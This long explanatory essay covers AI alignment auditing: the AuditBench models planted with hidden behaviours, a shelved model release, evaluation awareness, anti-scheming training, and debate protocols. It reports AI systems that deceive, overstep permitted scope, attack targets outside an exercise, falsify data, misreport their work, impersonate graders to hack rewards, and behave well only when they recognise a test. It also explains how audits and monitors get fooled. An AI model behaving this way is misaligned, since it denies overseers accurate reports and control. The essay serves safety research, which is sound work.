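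AuditBench does include models trained to hide their behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. These included a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained all the models not to confess. They had some models imitate guarded replies, and for others they also penalised the original confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours, the two ways of planting them and the two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

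The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The averages over all 56 models include:

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
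| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper is another AI model that writes many different prompts at once. Without it, the auditor never used plain-text continuation, a useful tool, in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled the auditor. When it altered a model's activations to make the model more honest, the model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the auditor investigated them. The auditor also misread good evidence in one case, where Petri's summaries accurately described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the auditor took this for flattery. An audit therefore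 needs more than tools that find evidence, because someone still has to think of the right explanation.

The training method affected the auditor's success as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models trained on documents and then trained to imitate guarded replies, but in only 22.2 per cent on models trained on demonstrations and then penalised for confessing. On this harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the results worse. Plain-text continuation with a helper succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models trained on documents, probably because those models had read descriptions of their own behaviour and could reproduce them. Access to activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group, but slightly lowered it on models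 penalised for confessing.

An aim that develops through reward-based training might resemble the harder group, because the training data may contain no document that describes it. A more capable auditor might do better than Haiku. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that all their models may be easier to audit than real ones, since training on a single narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal states. The benchmark also allows ten guesses, and every model in it has a hidden behaviour, so an auditor could do well on it and still raise many false alarms in practice.

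### A failed test that stopped a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Internal tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. The model also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. It sometimes used external tools or services even when this could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal did not name.

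OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. Meanwhile, it had improved at finishing tasks instead of stopping short, which OpenAI calls avoiding "model laziness". Digital Trends reported that Jain told the Journal it remains difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The overreach could therefore be a side effect of rewarding persistence rather than the result of a long-term aim that the model was concealing.

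OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of what its tests found, so audits can affect decisions even when a company has commercial reasons to go ahead. But these failures were visible to testers, who can compare a model's account of its work with a record of its actions and check whether it had permission for each step. A model that hides well would give accurate accounts and stay within its limits whenever it might be under test. It could pass both evaluations and be released without any news report of a problem. The Astra decision is therefore good evidence that OpenAI will act on a visible failure, but it gives almost no indication of how many hidden failures its tests miss.

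According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI plans to look for the root cause and keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, using further reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. If that training uses tasks similar to those in the two evaluations, passing those evaluations later will be weak evidence of improvement, and OpenAI will need tests that played no part in the training.

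## What is a clean test worth if the model can tell it is being tested?

New tests will help OpenAI only if its next model can't tell that they are tests. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". A short calculation shows how much it can reduce the value of a clean result.

Suppose developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is misaligned before they audit it. The audit catches 80 per cent of misaligned models and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound ones. Then suppose that misaligned models learn to recognise the tests, and the catch rate falls to 20 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real audit. For 1,000 models, they give:

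| Illustrative figures | Audit catches 80% | Audit catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models that pass, out of 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Sound models that pass, out of 900 | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model which passes is misaligned | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The last row adds a false alarm rate, f, to the earlier formula for a model that passes an audit. With m again the probability of misalignment and e the share of misaligned models that the audit misses, it is

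me/(me + (1 − m)(1 − f)).

Repeating the weaker audit may not help. Its catch rate could be 20 per cent because 75 of the 100 misaligned models recognise every test, while the audit catches 80 per cent of the other 25. In that case 80 misaligned models pass the first audit. A second audit with fresh tests catches four more, leaving 76, and raises false alarms on about 43 of the 855 sound models. A model that passes both audits still has an 8.6 per cent chance of being misaligned.

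The value of a clean result also depends on how often aligned models fail the audit. If they failed the weaker audit 20 per cent of the time, as often as misaligned ones, a clean result would leave the developers' estimate unchanged at 10 per cent.

### How researchers measure recognition

The simplest method is to read a model's chain of thought, the working text it writes before it answers, and count how often it mentions a test. OpenAI has another model do this reading in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model. The report calls all reasoning about grading, reward or monitoring "metagaming", and uses "oversight gaming" only for cases where the model appears to act on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement relies on interpreting the text and doesn't establish what caused the behaviour.

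Counting how often a model mentions being tested misses the cases where it recognizes a test but doesn't write that down. These cases may be becoming more common. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It could also do much more than its predecessor without written reasoning.

Researchers can instead ask a model directly whether it is looking at a test, as Needham and colleagues did in a 2025 study described in The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. They showed nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents using tools. On ordinary chat, the best models scored between 0.71 and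 0.77, below the 0.81 that human reviewers scored.

A direct question shows what a model can work out when prompted, which may differ from what it notices unprompted. The question can also reveal that it is a test, and all nine models guessed "test" too often. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses both whether models can tell tests from real use and whether they tend to do so unprompted. The tests placed four models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a simulated AI company as research assistants.

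Researchers can use a probe to look for signs that a model recognizes a test, even when the model never says so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that probe readings agree only partly with what models write. The agreement varies with the model, the layer and how researchers take the reading. In Olmo, a family of open models, signs of recognition were present after pretraining, grew when developers trained the models on example answers, and then stayed stable. Developers therefore can't assume that recognition comes only from the last stages of training.

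Like a probe for truthfulness, a probe for whether a model recognizes a test may pick up some other difference between its examples. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) contrasts test prompts, some of them school math problems, with real chat logs, so a probe fitted to the math problems and chat logs might detect arithmetic. The paper sorts the cues that models mention into three kinds: the format of a question, memory of a known benchmark, and context that suggests someone is testing a particular ability. It reports that larger models rely less on format and more on context, so rewriting a multiple-choice question as a casual message is less likely to hide the test from them.

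### Training models not to scheme

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which describes their attempt to train models not to scheme. They used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason through written rules before it acts. The rules were meant to stop covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. After the training, the models took fewer covert actions in tests, but there was evidence that some of the improvement came from evaluation awareness, meaning that the models recognised they were being tested.

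This makes it hard to know whether the result would hold in real use. A model might have learned to follow the rules everywhere, or it might have learned to recognize situations in which someone is checking. Either would lower the rate of covert actions in tests. To tell which happened, researchers have to vary how strongly the model believes it is being tested while keeping the situation the same.

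Leaving out anti-scheming training wouldn't avoid the problem. In an experimental training run focused on capabilities, evaluation awareness rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. One possible reason is that a model can score better on graded tasks by thinking about what the grader rewards. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) argues that researchers should study this reasoning now, because in more capable models it could support deception during training or help a model get around oversight. OpenAI later reported that metagaming also rose slightly during the training of GPT-6 Astra, by an amount that varied with the dataset.

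### Recognition can make behaviour worse

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that models behaved worse in tests than in real use, the opposite of what people usually fear. They tested whether an AI agent respects a warning or restriction it meets during its work, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

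Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models studied did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, but also, wrongly, in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

What a model thought the test was for mattered most. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of runs when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. This is understandable, because a model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it.

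Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the model. Telling it only that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong one lowered that rate. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with Codex records, where the matching was approximate. The test was still of some use for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that scored better on it also tended to do better in real use.

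A smaller experiment, reported in the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), shows the more worrying pattern. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts at one task. When the prompt began by saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. This seems compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's result, because the line reveals both that this is a test and what it measures. peralice calls the work "very tentative", and the comparison covers only one environment.

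Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic model that became more dangerous when it saw a grader. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. In ordinary conversations, the model still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. A test that the model recognized would exaggerate its danger in ordinary conversation, but the danger would be real wherever its work resembled a graded task.

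A model can also do harm because it wrongly believes it is in a test. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes identified real flaws in the simulation.

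If the model attacked only because it correctly recognised the simulation, these runs are weaker evidence about what it would do outside one. But the institute points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers went beyond their permitted scope after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated. Doubt about whether an opportunity is real may deter a model that fears being caught, as in the earlier calculation, but can make another reckless if it thinks nothing is at stake.

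### Suppressing the sense of being tested

Researchers can try to make a model treat a test as real by changing its activations. One way is to record activations on examples of tests and of real use, and subtract the average for real use from the average for tests. This gives a direction, v, that roughly represents "this is a test". While the model works through a safety test, the researchers replace its activations h with

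h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. They then compare its behaviour with and without the change. If misbehaviour increases, some of the model's good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, often recognised its alignment tests and then, in Anthropic's words, "would generally behave unusually well". Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that when Anthropic suppressed this recognition, misbehaviour rose in some cases, but the model remained at least as aligned as its predecessors. Recognition therefore seems to explain some of its good behaviour, but probably not all of its improvement over earlier models.

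Anthropic repeated some of its tests on Claude Opus 4.6 under suppression the following year. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's findings that suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour and had little effect on the model's unspoken recognition of the test. The modest increases are less reassuring if that recognition remained. If suppression mostly stops a model from mentioning the test, its behaviour may stay the same because it still knows it is being tested.

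An increase in misbehaviour is also hard to interpret. Safety tests often contain temptations, secrets and moral dilemmas, so a direction computed from them may partly represent "this is a situation that calls for care". Subtracting it could make a model careless for reasons unrelated to tests. Researchers can subtract unrelated directions of the same size to check whether any disturbance has a similar effect, but this won't separate two meanings that share one direction. Computing the direction from tests and real conversations that contain the same dilemmas would help.

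### Findings in recent system cards

Apollo Research spent three days testing a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This apparent improvement is less certain because Astra often mentioned being evaluated. At one high reasoning setting, it did so in 41.1 per cent of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6 per cent.

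Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour did not provide substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned. That seems right for a model with a hidden aim. The result is still useful for ruling out a model that openly falsifies data whenever it can.

OpenAI's next released version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better able to evade chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, according to its system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two models performed similarly on most alignment tests, but this doesn't establish that they are equally aligned, because a similar score is weaker evidence when the model recognises more of the tests.

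In June 2026, Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to say that it recognized a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), another LessWrong post, describes how the company also examines internal states. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal workings reviews each transcript from an automated audit. A judge then scores the evidence from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that an internal sense of being tested appears to have shaped a concrete choice.

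| Claude model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures are more informative than a count of mentions because they can include cases where the model recognised a test without saying so, and they concern the influence of that recognition on what the model does. But cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of that influence. The 43 per cent could include cases where the model became more careful, cases where it became reckless, and harmless changes such as a more detailed reply. Adjusting an audit's catch rate requires knowing how often recognition hid misbehaviour that would otherwise have appeared, so the percentage can't be used directly in the calculation at the start of this section.

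### More realistic tests

Developers are trying to give models fewer clues that they are being tested. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic uses scenarios based on real internal transcripts and supported by realistic infrastructure. Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and intends to keep other arguments for safety alongside these tests.

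In a method it calls deployment simulation, OpenAI takes a real conversation from employees' use of Codex, removes the last turn, and has the new model write it. Another model makes up the responses from any tools the new model uses, using a reconstructed copy of the original workspace. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 tasks. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

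The simulation was more convincing than many tests, though models still sometimes noticed it. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of cases and Sol's in 2.8 per cent, against 0.76 per cent in the original conversations. The last figure comes from a mixture of models, so the gap may also reflect differences between models, not just flaws in the simulation. OpenAI also asked a judge model to pick the real version from each pair of original and simulated work. It picked Astra's simulated version 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

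When OpenAI left out every task on which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra's advantage comes from recognising tests and saying so. Astra could still have recognised tests without mentioning them, which is a particular concern with a model that has more control over what it writes.

Test environments also have to become more realistic as models improve. OpenAI warns that an environment that seems real to one generation may look artificial to the next, because newer models are better at detecting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. A developer that runs the same tests on every generation could therefore see fewer failures each time even if the models were no better aligned.

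Watching models in real use avoids the artificial cues of a test, so OpenAI monitors models doing its internal work. But monitors miss some misbehaviour, and safeguards that block an action prevent researchers from learning what the model would have done next. Rare failures may take a long time to appear, and some are too dangerous to wait for. OpenAI therefore also gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to search for failures, changing the task after each attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, trying to cross the boundaries of a restricted environment to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. A failure found this way can be used as evidence even when the model suspects a test, provided the auditors can show that the same behaviour would occur in real use.

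## Can people judge which of two AI systems is right?

Suppose an AI auditor reports that a coding system hid a flaw in a program, and the coding system answers that the supposed flaw is a deliberate safeguard. The developers have to decide which is right. They can't simply believe the auditor, which may itself be mistaken or misaligned. They may not be able to tell by reading the program either, if they wanted an AI auditor because the program was too long or too difficult for them. In the Cold Takes analogy of the eight-year-old with the trillion-dollar company, one adult tells the child that a second adult is deceiving them, and the second adult denies it. Karnofsky thought it "genuinely uncertain" whether the child could work out the truth.

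AI systems can help a judge through critique or debate. In critique, one system lists the faults in another's work and the judge decides which are real. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question, usually over several rounds, before a judge who is less capable or less well informed than they are. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI model. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues unopposed for one answer. Karnofsky listed debate as one way to make the grades used in training more accurate.

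### Why an opponent might help

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A human judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument if the opposing AI can show them its weak point.

Suppose a system claims that a program is safe, and the claim rests on 1,024 basic facts, all of which must be true, but one is false. A judge who checked the facts in random order would need about 512 checks on average to find it. In a debate, the defender splits the facts into two halves of 512 and claims that both are entirely true. The opponent points to the half that contains the error, the defender splits that half into two sets of 256, and so on. After ten steps, one fact remains (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the judge checks it. A claim that rests on about a million facts needs 20 steps.

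Under the same procedure, a dishonest opponent loses if all 1,024 facts are true, because whichever halves it picks, it ends at a true fact. The honest side therefore wins whether the claim is sound or flawed, as long as the judge can check a basic fact and an honest opponent can find the error.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One AI system submits a large change to a program, and another objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which uses a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. A human judge can look up the installed version without understanding the rest of the program.

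This method suits an accusation of deception that the judge can settle by checking a fact, such as whether a system really ran the tests it reported. It works less well when both sides agree on everything the accused system did but disagree about why. The judge may then have no basic fact to check, unless the debaters can point to evidence in the system's activations.

### When nobody can find the flaw

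An honest opponent may know that a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the argument for it fails. An accountant can have the same problem when the bank balance shows that the books are wrong but no single entry looks false. Researchers who study AI debate call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048, a number whose prime factors nobody has published, is prime. A quick mathematical test shows that it isn't, so both debaters know the claim is false. The dishonest debater splits the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to find one of the unpublished factors to keep choosing the right range. If it guesses, it will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will decide for the dishonest debater.

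Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments arose unprompted in experiments that Barnes described in 2020. One remedy is to make the defender write out a complete argument that people can check, but the defender then has to document every part of a large program in advance, which gives up much of what made debate attractive.

In **prover-estimator debate**, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the last round, a person judges the basic claim they have reached.

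A simplified single round shows why this helps. Let p be Bob's probability for the chosen subclaim, and let z be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Alice gains z − p if she called the probability too low, and p − z if she called it too high. Suppose she makes ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. If Alice calls one of these probabilities too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is zero. She also can't profit from a flaw she can't locate. If all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.1 every time she calls a probability too low.

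The full protocol repeats this over many rounds and also rewards Alice for finding inconsistencies between Bob's estimates from one round to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's reward low without using much more computation than she does. But the number of subclaims in each round, q, has to stay small, because their bound on Bob's computation includes the factor 2³ᑫ, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

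The protocol also makes things harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every part of a true argument. Suppose that all 1,024 facts about the program are true, but Bob insists that exactly one is false and doesn't say which. He then gives each fact a 99.9 per cent probability of being true, which is almost right, even though he is completely wrong about the conclusion.

For this reason, the guarantee for an honest prover covers only "stable" arguments. In a stable argument, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is fairly small. When Alice presents 1,024 necessary facts in one step, ρ is 1,024. Repeatedly splitting them in half reduces ρ to 2 at each step, but the loss accumulates, and after ten splits the protocol guarantees an honest Alice an average gain of only 1/2,048. Brown-Cohen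 and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. For a program, Alice would need enough tests to make a good case even if Bob doubts each of them.

The protocol rejects a true argument if it is fragile and Alice can't find a sturdier one. This error is safe, but a developer could lose useful work. The proof for honest provers also assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim she raises. The whole scheme assumes that people judge the basic claims correctly and that training finds the best strategies. The result is mathematical, and a July 2026 version corrects a mistake in the definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.

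These guarantees also cover only the correctness of the answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters who follow the rules can still disclose unwanted information in the transcript. For example, a system could reveal a password while winning a fair debate about a program.

### Hidden evidence or better judgement?

In several early experiments, the debaters had read a story that the judge couldn't see, and the judge had to answer questions about it. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped in this setting. This result is useful for disputes where one side has seen a file or log that the judge hasn't. However, the debaters could quote the decisive passage, so debate may have helped because they were good at finding evidence rather than because the judge became better at weighing arguments.

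Reviewing this work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the story. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to mathematics, code and logic, and found smaller gains over consultancy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that judges answered more accurately when debaters had been trained to win, but not when consultants had been trained to persuade. This study also tested reading comprehension on long texts, so better use of evidence may explain part of the gain.

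Critique of code comes closer to testing judgement, because the judge has the whole program. OpenAI reported in 2024 that critic models helped people find flaws in AI-written code, but the critics also reported flaws that didn't exist. A person has to investigate each false alarm, and enough of them cancel out the time the critic saves.

Elasky and colleagues had a stronger model, the proposer, solve a problem and argue for its solution. A critic running on the same model then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge had access to everything except the correct answer. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only the proposer. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract puzzles from a benchmark called ARC-AGI-2. The researchers scored the judge with macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions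 so that a judge can't do well by approving every solution.

| Problems | Debaters | Judge | Gain from adding a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

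The two smallest differences could easily be chance. In the other three pairings, the judge approved 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before, so the critic did more than make the judge more suspicious of every solution. Approving a wrong solution is also the kind of error that matters most in training, because it rewards the model for producing that solution.

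Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often stopped checking the solution and summarised the critic's opinion instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the successful ones also involved the most capable models. Still, a developer could test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

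A single critique supplied nearly all the benefit, and later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. These judges therefore gained from a second opinion, but the experiment does not support the idea of narrowing a dispute step by step. It also did not test a dishonest critic, since the critic was free to agree with the proposer and was not told to mislead.

### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 507 people in which the debaters had no source hidden from the judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The human judges chose between two statements before and after the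 debate. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

| What the judges received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

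The improvements with debate and with both kinds of voting were statistically significant. But a single judge who had read a debate was still wrong more than four times in ten, compared with five in ten for guessing. The debate group started well below the group with one adviser and had more room to improve, so the difference in their final scores, about 9 points, is a fairer measure of the benefit than the 16-point rise.

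Voting would help a great deal if people made independent errors. If each judge is right with probability 0.576, a majority of three is right 61 per cent of the time, and a majority of about 115 is right 95 per cent of the time. But people share misconceptions, and on a question that misleads most of them, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong. A developer could also use judges' confidence, acting on the verdicts they are most confident in and examining the other disputes more closely. Across the debate and discussion groups, verdicts given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, but they made up only 27.6 per cent of all verdicts.

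Carro and colleagues got less consistent results with AI judges. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers prompted some AI judges with a true belief and others with a false one, then had them discuss the debate in panels of seven. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time but a wrong one only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. Adding copies of the same judge is therefore a poor substitute for using different judges. Companies still have a strong reason to use AI judges, because people can't read the millions of words an AI system may produce on a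 single task.

### Training models by debate

When developers train models on a judge's verdicts, the models also learn which bad arguments the judge accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model supplies the grades. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They did not train the judge, and they used the true answers only to measure the results.

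The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained Alice without Bob, and also trained her on the true answers.

Alice soon learned to deceive the judge when Bob, the critic, was absent. Her grades rose while her accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. When Bob was present, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

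Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with Bob, at 74.7 per cent compared with 72.6 per cent without him. With the true answers it was 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and perfect grading. The stability matters more in practice, because a developer without the true answers can't see when accuracy begins to fall and so doesn't know when to stop.

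Bob didn't become a reliable critic. In early trials without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge. The researchers had to limit his critiques to 50–150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. They think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the model's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

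The researchers also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length. Bob then invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the question. When Alice could reply, her accuracy came close to its level with the normal judge. Rebuttals made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, but they helped here, where the judge was weak and the critic had learned to bluff.

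Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare Bob to a lawyer who makes the strongest possible case regardless of the truth. They keep only Alice's first answer at deployment, so they don't mind if Bob lied during training, as long as Alice learned to solve problems correctly. This is reasonable for training, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether a particular accusation is true. Late in training, Bob rarely conceded, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, so an accuser trained this way would accuse honest and deceptive systems alike.

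A developer might instead reward the critic for leading the judge to the truth. When the researchers tried this, using the true answers to set the reward, Bob improved only slowly. It was easier for him to exploit the judge's weaknesses than to correct its mistakes. He could learn to recognise wrong solutions when they asked him to act as the judge, so his main difficulty was convincing another judge.

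Kenton and colleagues also tested an Alice instructed to give wrong answers. The rewards still raised her accuracy to a similar peak as without the instruction. They describe this as a relatively mild test and leave misbehaviour learned in training to future work. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned debaters could collude to fool the judge, so they recommend starting debate training before the debaters become misaligned.

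### Persuasion without an opponent

Debate relies on a judge who can resist a persuasive liar, at least when someone argues against the lie. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive AI systems are without an opponent arguing the other side, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The whole project covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

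The AI systems shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than members of the public did, and by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. Coaching the debaters against the AI made no statistically significant difference to their persuasiveness. The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length.

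The amount of information seems to explain much of the advantage. An unrestricted AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one made about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

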